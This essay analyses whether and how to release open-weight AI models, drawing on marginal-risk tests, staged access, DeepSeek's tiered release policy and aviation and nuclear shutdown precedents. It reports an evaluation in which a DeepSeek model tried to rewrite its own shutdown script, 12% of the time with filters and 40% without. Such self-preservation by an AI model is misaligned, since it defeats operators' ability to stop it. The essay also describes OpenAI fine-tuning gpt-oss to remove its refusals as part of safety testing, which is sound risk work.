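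He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that two conditions were met. First, the release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. Second, blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just move access to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

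The second question is flawed when several countries can publish similar models, because each government can truthfully answer that blocking its own companies would achieve little, even if all the governments could achieve a lot by acting together.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) supports the same default because the evidence of risk is weak. It treats a risk estimate as a combination of probability, severity and degree of confidence, and argues that governments should not restrict a general-purpose technology based on estimates that deserve little confidence. Others besides developers can also prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences.

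Sharing responsibility works well against carelessness, because a company that wants a safe product will limit what the model can do. It works less well against a criminal who downloads the weights, builds the product and uses it, since that leaves only the outside defences.

AI Frontiers would accept a legal duty to have outsiders test a frontier model before release, share the findings with government institutes and document the decision. Özcan and colleagues, who want proof first, also ask for tests. But if the tests are inconclusive, Özcan and colleagues would hold the weights back, while AI Frontiers would let the developer publish them.

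### The marginal risk test

Defenders of openness mostly judge a release by its marginal risk. The idea appeared in a policy brief that, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts, asked people to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then turned it into a six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapting a method from computer security. They worked through two cases:

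| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Measure the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
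| 3. List existing defences | Defenders run the same tools first and pay people who report flaws | Online platforms can remove the images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful use | Large numbers of images, and models that users can tune to one victim |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against it | Defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
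| 6. State the assumptions | The balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically | People will keep misusing published models even if later ones are safe |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. This helped to explain why researchers disagreed so much, since they had often answered different parts of the question. Kapoor and colleagues also said that their test was not a complete rule for release decisions, because it covers only risks that somebody has thought of and doesn't weigh harms against benefits.

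OpenAI used a comparison of this kind before publishing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Its researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

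The biology version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's own tests and scored lower on the rest. On outside tests it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available to the public.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so its model's lead over them was probably smaller than it looked. But it also compared its model with a version of o3 that had no refusals and was not available to the public. Wallace and colleagues treated that version as the most an attacker could extract from o3 by jailbreaking. If jailbreaks recover less, the open release added more risk than the comparison with o3 suggests.

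The test also affects the previous section's calculation about waiting. There, a release had a one-in-ten chance of causing a harm of 60, waiting was worth 7, and publishing now was worth 3. If other public models already make 50 of that 60 possible, the release risks adding a harm of only 10, so publishing now is worth 8, which is more than waiting.

However, a model that duplicates existing dangers may also duplicate existing benefits. If five-sixths of the benefit was already available too, every figure in the example shrinks in the same proportion, and waiting is again the better choice. The marginal-risk argument therefore supports publishing only when the release adds more new benefit than new danger, perhaps by serving a neglected language or ending dependence on a single supplier.

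### What has changed since 2024

The US government adopted the marginal approach early, in July 2024, when NTIA recommended that it monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for now. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it came from the weights being public, was greater than the risk from other technology, and went beyond what already published models made possible. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released. By January 2025 most experts agreed that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

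American policy still leans towards openness. Open-weight models made by US companies are reportedly exempt from the government's new voluntary review of frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). For Chinese models, Washington has relied on procurement bans and technical defences instead of a general ban (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

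The models have changed much more than the policy. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no one who had successfully used an open model to find software flaws automatically, and in August 2025 AI Frontiers still called the help that the best models gave criminals negligible. By September 2026 OpenAI's hosted model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone may be able to download a model like Astra by the autumn of 2027. The software case in the table needs reassessing before then, starting with its assumption about attack and defence.

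### Permanence as a benefit

The permanence of a release also protects the people who use the model. In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 14 technologies to the prohibited section of the country's list of controlled technology exports and 26 to the restricted section. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

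The draft would control the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and direct software connections. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and excluded technology already made public through open releases from the controls. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

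In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. A company in Brazil or Kenya that has built its business on downloaded Chinese weights might not get the next version, but it keeps the one it has. A competitor that uses the same model through the developer's servers has no such protection, although the draft does not restrict its access. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

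American suppliers can also cut off access. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought it reasonable to worry about US government limits on open models after Claude Fable 5, a hosted Anthropic model, was suspended in June 2026. People who hold the weights don't need a closed provider's promises of access and privacy, which AI Frontiers calls "parchment guarantees".

Scientists benefit from a model that stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments that used them. A downloaded model remains available as long as somebody keeps the file. Researchers can also remove its safeguards when these get in the way, for instance when simulating how people talk online, including the insults they use.

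The third benefit is that open weights spread power more widely. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it may do, whereas anyone can adapt an open one. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. With many different models in use, a single flaw should also affect fewer products, although Tse and colleagues note that flaws spread widely when most applications are built on a few open models.

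Open weights give users only limited independence from the original developer. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares them with open-source software, whose users can take the source code and develop it in a new direction. Someone who has only a model's weights can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it, because the training data is missing. Users therefore still depend on the developer for major improvements. If China stopped releasing open models, existing users could keep using the ones they had, but those models would slowly fall behind.

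### When the comparison goes out of date

A developer judges marginal risk on the day of release, but copies of the weights last long after that. Tse and colleagues say that the comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow, since other people can retrain the model or give it better tools. They recommend new tests whenever the training methods, tools or form of release change. If the model is already public, a worrying result is useful only as a warning to defenders.

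The existing models used for comparison can also change after a release. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights because a hosted model is already just as dangerous. If the host then improves its safeguards or withdraws its model, the published weights become the easiest source of the dangerous ability.

Small additions can also accumulate. If a rule allowed any release that added no more than 10% to the harm that public models already make possible, and each release then counted as part of the starting point for the next, the possible harm could more than double after eight releases and reach nearly ten times the original after 24. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases by comparison with earlier ones. NTIA had also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute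 another.

The simplest repair is to add a fixed limit on possible harm. In the example, the fifth release would fail if the limit were one and a half times the original level. Defenders of openness can accept this and keep the marginal test, which would still prevent a government from restricting models that add nothing to the possible harm. But somebody has to set the limit, and Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

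Supporters of openness also reply that defences improve over time, partly because open models help people build them, so more capable models need not cause more harm. That may be true of software, where a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on the effectiveness of measures to make society more resilient to AI.

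Supporters of release can also argue that an old model matters less as stronger ones appear, because a serious attacker will use the best one available. This argument is good when the attacker needs the most advanced abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, but it fails when an old model is good enough. Someone who wants to fake sexual images of a classmate does not need this year's image generator, and the versions people downloaded in 2023 still work.

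## The case for release in separately approved steps

Advocates of staged release want a separate approval each time a developer widens access to a model, starting with its own staff and ending with the public. They put publishing the weights last because nobody can undo it.

### Five levels of access

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
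| Internal use | The developer's staff | It can stop, change or delete the model | Anything the model has already done to outside computers |
| Selected partners | Chosen organisations, through the developer's servers | It can close their accounts | What the partners have learned or made |
| Hosted service | Anyone who signs up | It can change the safeguards, restore an old version or end access | Outputs that users have kept, including any they use for distillation |
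| Weights for vetted parties | People who accept conditions | It can refuse new applicants and end licences | Copies that a holder keeps or leaks |
| Public weights | Anyone | It can take down its own download page | Almost everything else |

A developer gives up control slowly over the first three levels, because the weights stay on servers it controls. It loses much more at the fourth, when it gives the weights to vetted researchers. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to applicants it had approved, and they leaked in March 2023. A developer considering the fourth level should want nearly as much evidence as it would want before publishing the weights.

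Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped at the second level with Project Glasswing in 2026. It gave selected organisations access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. The project used the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of an ability and its wide availability. Anthropic could close a partner's account at any time, but the partner would still know about any flaws it had found. The drawback is that the developer chooses who gets the head start, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may be left out.

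### Why one approval is not enough

Hosting a model first is usually better than waiting, because the public gets most of the benefit while the developer learns whether the model is harmful. In the invented example from the section on proof, publishing at once was worth 3 and holding the model back for one period was worth 7. If the developer hosts the model for that period instead, the delay takes only 0.5 off the benefit of 10, because people are already using it. In the one case in ten where the model turns out to be harmful, the developer switches it off after a loss of 6. Hosting first is then worth 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 6, or about 8.

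Hosting a model first beats publishing it at once if the hosted period exposes at least about one harmful model in eleven, whereas holding the model back had to expose one in three to do so. That is true even though the developer publishes any harmful model that the hosted period misses, and the full harm follows.

But developers learn less about published weights from a hosted period than this suggests. Criminals may avoid a service that monitors them, and the hosted model runs behind filters that a downloaded copy lacks. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, measured part of that difference in November 2026 in an evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Even if the 12% rate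 justified hosting the model, the decision to publish its weights should depend on the 40% rate.

*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan and colleagues wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a tiered system of this kind. A model's demonstrated safety and the context of its use would decide how open it becomes, instead of ideology or precedent. Tiers partly answer the complaint that demanding proof of safety causes deaths by delaying access to models. A model that fails the test for publication can stay on its developer's servers, where doctors and programmers can still use it.

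### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 are among the best examples of evidence gathered specifically for the last step. As the previous section described, the company retrained the model as a well-funded attacker might. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the version OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human experts, a result that testing only the release version would have missed.

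The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The version trained on hacking competitions did worse than o3 when OpenAI tested it on harder puzzles and five simulated computer networks.

Wallace and colleagues also checked a safeguard meant to keep working after publication. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related data sets, hoping to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so halving the data seems to have achieved very little.

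According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test method, but its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) did not cover whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI therefore had an outside check on its evidence but made the decision alone.

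OpenAI had recently launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High capability in biology, as a hosted service. So the company kept its more dangerous model behind safeguards it could change and published a weaker one. This is roughly what advocates of staged release want developers to do.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek put this kind of practice into written rules on 3 December 2026, when it posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The summary was gone from the company's website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies that readers had saved. It is unclear why DeepSeek removed the summary or whether the rules still apply.

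DeepSeek says in the summary that it remains committed to open weights. But under the policy, hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate approvals, and permission to host does not carry over. The rules cover four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large groups or important decision-makers
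- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

In each area, DeepSeek's testers must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release make the risk acceptable. When assessing weights for publication, they must also test the model without the hosted version's filters. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that the assessment must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much risk the release adds, both on its own and combined with earlier releases.

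DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
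| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk it will not accept. It took them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where the model runs, who might misuse it and what ability the model would give that person. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

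Judging each risk separately is probably the best part of the policy. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would get the strictest treatment, whereas an average score would hide the danger. Under these rules, gpt-oss would probably have been rated L2 in biology, since its retrained version was slightly ahead of the open models available then and behind the best hosted ones. OpenAI's process was also close to what DeepSeek now requires at L2.

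However, reports of DeepSeek's policy describe removing the filters around a model but do not mention retraining the model to stop refusing. If DeepSeek omits this retraining, refusals could hide a dangerous ability, as they did when the unmodified gpt-oss scored zero.

### A standard that moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other companies' models, which keep improving. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on some scale of hacking ability and the best open one scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 100 is L3, and the company can publish it only with a documented safety margin. A year later, the best closed model scores 160 and the best open one 130. The same DeepSeek model is now L1, and the company could publish it after an ordinary assessment, although the model's abilities have not changed.

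Defenders of the marginal risk test would say this is correct, because by then anyone can download something stronger. That is often a good answer, but the strongest open model may need a rack of specialised chips, while a slightly weaker one may run on a laptop. Publishing the weaker model would then give the ability to many people who could not have used the stronger one, and DeepSeek's ranking by ability alone would not account for this.

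DeepSeek's red lines could serve as the fixed limit that the previous section suggested adding to any relative test. But the red-line analysis starts only at L2, and a model can drop below that level because its rivals have improved. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring the analysis for every model above some absolute level of ability, whatever other models are available. Its record of how much each release adds to earlier ones might also help by revealing a gradual build-up, provided that someone acts on it.

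The comparison can also make DeepSeek's rules stricter. It uses as its reference closed models that customers can access online. If American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, the reference stays lower and a new DeepSeek model reaches L3 sooner. The same model may be only L2 if those companies host their strongest models. One company's reversible decision to host a model can therefore loosen the rules for another company's permanent release.

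### Who gives the approval

Approving each step separately does little good if the same people always say yes. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The committee can invite outside experts but does not have to. The policy keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them, which should help. But ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin at L3. Outsiders would therefore have to trust the company at the step where a mistake is permanent.

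The company's record gives them little reason to. In July 2026 DeepSeek received one of three failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments by other developers had also weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies published a log of changes with reasons. A summary that disappears from a website within a day is an extreme case of the same problem.

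### Steps that rivals can skip

The benefit of releasing in steps also depends on other developers doing the same. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. These promises are voluntary too, and only a government can bind a company that makes no such promise.

Tech Policy Press argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials cannot have seen the open release of three recent Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, as an unacceptable risk. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, sees signs of a change, as the title of its *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* indicates.

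Beijing also has reasons to keep most weights public. China has less computing power than the United States, and foreigners who download a model run it on their own chips. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, argues that countries adopting Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards and rules that go with them. In *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025), Meinhardt and Nong judged that government support had played a substantial part in the success of China's open models, but saw no guarantee that the support would last. The most likely result is a system that holds back a few of the strongest models and allows the release of the rest.

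An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary US review of frontier models, which reportedly exempts American open-weight models. The review therefore covers hosted models, which a company can withdraw if the reviewers have missed something, but strangely omits the ones it cannot withdraw. An American developer could publish a model's weights as soon as it releases the model, without taking part in the review.

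A rival that skips the steps also weakens them for every developer whose rules are relative to what others have released. If another company published weights as strong as the best closed model, the open-weight reference in DeepSeek's policy would immediately rise to that level. DeepSeek could then publish any weaker model as L1, without a red-line analysis or a vote of its committee.

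## How aircraft are grounded and reactors ordered to shut down

The four views on AI release all assume that when a product can be recalled, a company or regulator can stop a faulty one soon after the fault appears. In the invented example from the section on proof, a recall cut the loss caused by a harmful release from 60 to 6. Aviation and nuclear power are good tests of that assumption because their regulators have some of the strongest withdrawal powers. Once they order a grounding or shutdown, almost every aircraft or reactor stops within days, and often within hours. But they have sometimes taken months to decide, and 157 people died when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed during one such delay.

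### One bad flight and 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025 the nose of an Airbus A320 operating JetBlue flight 1230 dipped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft briefly lost height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. In its first technical assessment, Airbus identified a possible fault in the elevator aileron computer, which moves the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. A software update had introduced the weakness, according to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency.

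Under the American rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, a fault report leads to a directive when the FAA finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type. The FAA can make this finding even if nobody has died. In the A320's case, the danger was that the computer might move the elevators sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

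On 28 November EASA, which oversees Airbus designs, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers. The FAA sent a matching emergency directive to US owners the same day. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect, but they may skip this step when the delay would endanger the public. The directive therefore applied to each owner from the day they received it. The formal version, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), extended it to everyone else on 6 January. The public could comment until 19 February, long after most airlines had finished the work.

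Every directive sets a compliance time, which may be months for a crack that grows slowly. For the A320 it was before the next flight. An operator could still make up to three ferry flights to move an aircraft to a place where mechanics could work on it, but without passengers and not on long routes far from any diversion airport. An owner may use a different repair if the FAA agrees that it is safe enough. Altering the aircraft doesn't exempt the owner from a directive, and each flight in breach of one is a separate violation.

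The order covered about 6,000 aircraft worldwide (ch-aviation, 2025), but it did not ground the whole type, because aircraft with a sound computer could stay in service. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Newer ones were repaired by reversing the recent software update, which took a few hours at most. IndiGo, an Indian airline, had corrected nearly all of its roughly 200 affected aircraft by the next morning and cancelled no flights. Avianca, a Latin American airline, was disrupted much more and stopped selling tickets until 8 December.

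The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft of the family on the US register and estimated that about 550 needed the work, at three hours and $255 each. The $140,250 total excludes parts, for which the agency had no figures, and the cost of cancelled flights. The repair was still very cheap for a fault that could, in the worst case, break up an airliner.

Although every aircraft's owner was known, it was not immediately clear which aircraft had the faulty part. American Airlines first estimated that about 340 of its aircraft were affected, then cut the number to 209 after Airbus clarified the list. The emergency order also needed correcting, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced it in July 2026, after a two-week public consultation in April. The new directive kept the original repair, clarified which computers counted as faulty, and let airlines install later versions that do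 not have the fault. Regulators can write an emergency order in a day partly because they can later replace it with a better one.

### Grounding before anyone knows the cause

An airworthiness directive works best when the FAA knows what is wrong and how to fix it. If it knows neither, it can instead issue an emergency order of prohibition, which forbids flying without naming a repair. The FAA administrator only has to decide that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. An operator has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the aircraft are grounded before then.

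When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, it cited only "the possibility of a shared cause" for the type's two crashes. The order still allowed special permits for flights without passengers, for example to reach a storage base or test repairs. Boeing could therefore work on a new design while the existing planes carried no passengers.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The FAA had used the milder tool first. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent the wrong nose angle to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which responded by pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots about the software.

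Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It reminded pilots how to regain control if the aircraft's automatic trim ran away, but it did not change MCAS. The FAA regarded the directive as a stopgap until Boeing redesigned the software.

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, if MCAS were never changed, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, later examined it in detail. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the Lion Air crash.

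The committee staff accused the agency of gambling with the public's safety. On the FAA's own numbers, the chance of another crash before the repair was about 2%. The figure of 15 crashes is for 30 years without a repair, and the FAA expected Boeing to have one by July 2019. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years) is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years, and roughly 350 aircraft flying for seven months make up about 200 aircraft-years.

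The FAA's decision to wait depended on an estimate that assumed only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. Evidence inside Boeing already put that assumption in doubt. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, while FAA guidance allows four. The pilot called the result catastrophic, and Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about it. If one pilot in ten had failed to respond in time, the same calculation would put the chance of another crash before July at about one in five.

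On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The EU, China, Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries banned the type within 48 hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*. On the evening of 12 March the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials the overlaid tracks of the Ethiopian flight and the Lion Air 737 MAX that had crashed in October 2018. Boeing also told them that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps were retracted, and the MCAS flight-control software works only when they are. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

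The other regulators had no better evidence than the FAA, but they grounded the 737 MAX until the crashes could be explained, while the FAA let it keep flying until there was evidence linking them. The FAA had some reason to be cautious about grounding. In 1979 it grounded the DC-10 after a crash, then lifted the ban about a month later, once investigators had made clear that the design was not at fault. They eventually blamed a faulty maintenance procedure. The grounding was expensive for airlines, but they could fly the aircraft again afterwards. Waiting too long to ground the 737 MAX led to deaths, which no later order could reverse.

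Once the order came, the FAA knew exactly whom it concerned. FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) counted 387 aircraft worldwide, 74 of them on the US register, and named all 59 operators. The American ban lasted 20 months. When it ended on 18 November 2020, FAA (2021) listed what had to happen before passengers could board again:

- Boeing's design changes had to be in place on each aircraft.
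- The FAA had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training.
- Airlines had to carry out maintenance on aircraft that had stood parked.
- FAA staff had to check each newly built aircraft individually before certifying it.

When the FAA lifted the ban, it explained that an airworthiness directive replaced the emergency order for US-registered aircraft already in service. By then the agency knew the fault and how to fix it, so it no longer needed a blanket ban. Regulators abroad decided for themselves when the aircraft could return.

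The long grounding also revealed faults unrelated to the crashes. Bundles of electrical wiring ran too close together in about 12 places. Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected. A second software fault could have disengaged the autopilot during the final approach. Supporters of iterative deployment are right that people learn from using a product, but in this case they also learned a good deal from taking it out of use.

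### Orders to shut down a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the country and can modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order. The federal rule *Orders* (eCFR) normally gives the licence holder 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. The NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it or if the violation was deliberate.

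The reactor's operator can then argue that the order rests on mere suspicion, and NRC staff have to show that they had adequate evidence. But the reactor must stay shut down while the case is heard, because the official hearing it cannot pause the order. Even if that official sides with the operator, the order stays in force until the commissioners have considered the matter.

The NRC used this power at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 its regional office received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours; the other had already stopped for refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that one or more of the staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least the previous five months, and that managers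 knew or should have known.

The NRC ordered the shutdown because of how the staff behaved, not because of any equipment fault. It could do this because it licenses the people who run a reactor as well as the reactor. It required a detailed plan for correcting the staff's conduct before either unit could restart, which took two years. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties.

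### Why a stopped reactor still needs care

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, which operators can stop within seconds by inserting control rods. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power at the moment of shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. Davis-Besse in Ohio supplied 882 megawatts of electricity, and half a percent of the total heat from a reactor that size is more than 10 megawatts, enough to boil away well over ten tonnes of water an hour.

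A reactor's fuel can melt if the cooling fails, even long after the chain reaction has stopped. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. A tsunami then cut off the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

An order to shut down a reactor removes most of the danger but not all of it, so the NRC cannot send everyone home. The same company has to go on looking after the plant, even if it has run it badly.

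### The order that the NRC did not issue

At Davis-Besse, high-pressure water cools the fuel inside a steel vessel, and metal tubes pass through the vessel's six-inch-thick lid. In spring 2001 inspectors found large cracks in similar tubes at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection requires a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the reactor stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

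NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant. The heading of one draft of NRC's *Order Modifying License* made it effective immediately, and a later version (2001) moved the date to 31 December 2001. According to NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, the head of the NRC's reactor office signed the order and it went to the commissioners on 21 November. The NRC never issued it and instead compromised with the company on a shutdown in mid-February.

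In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found cracked tubes and a pineapple-sized cavity beside them. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the cracks and eaten through the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, was holding back the water, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had given way, the cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004.

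GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, criticised how the NRC had decided to wait. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so it borrowed its guidance on requests to change a licence. The auditors thought its risk estimate was too low and did not account for uncertainty. Even that estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts.

Issuing the order would have closed Davis-Besse only about six weeks earlier, and the corrosion had probably been spreading for several years. The larger failure was that nobody had recognised it. NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not realise how serious this could be. The agency also inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. The NRC replied that it has to rely heavily on licence holders for complete and accurate information,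 which the law obliges them to provide. That is true, but it means a regulator that can stop a plant at once may not know that it should.

The draft order had some effect, since FirstEnergy agreed to shut down about six weeks sooner than it had planned. GAO counted only one order to shut down an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years, the one at Peach Bottom. Companies may usually have given in before the agency needed to issue an order, or the agency may have been reluctant to use its strongest power. The Davis-Besse case partly supports both explanations.

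### Why almost every unit stops, and why it may stop late

Aviation and nuclear regulators oversee a small number of known operators, whose licences can be revoked. An airliner also needs an airport and a licensed crew every time it flies. Manufacturers and operators must by law report certain faults, so regulators don't have to find every fault themselves. Car recalls reach a smaller share of the affected vehicles because they depend on millions of private owners bringing their cars in. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, in June 2026 was closer to a grounding than to a recall.

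These advantages help after the decision to stop, but much less before it:

| Case | Early warning | When use stopped | Time between | Return to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family | One aircraft's nose dips, 30 October 2025 | 28–30 November 2025, until repaired | About a month | Mostly within hours or days |
| 737 MAX | First crash, 29 October 2018 | 13 March 2019 in the US | 135 days | From November 2020 |
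| Peach Bottom | Report to the NRC, 24 March 1987 | By 2 April 1987 | About nine days | Two years later |
| Davis-Besse | NRC asks for inspections, August 2001 | Mid-February 2002 | About six months | March 2004 |

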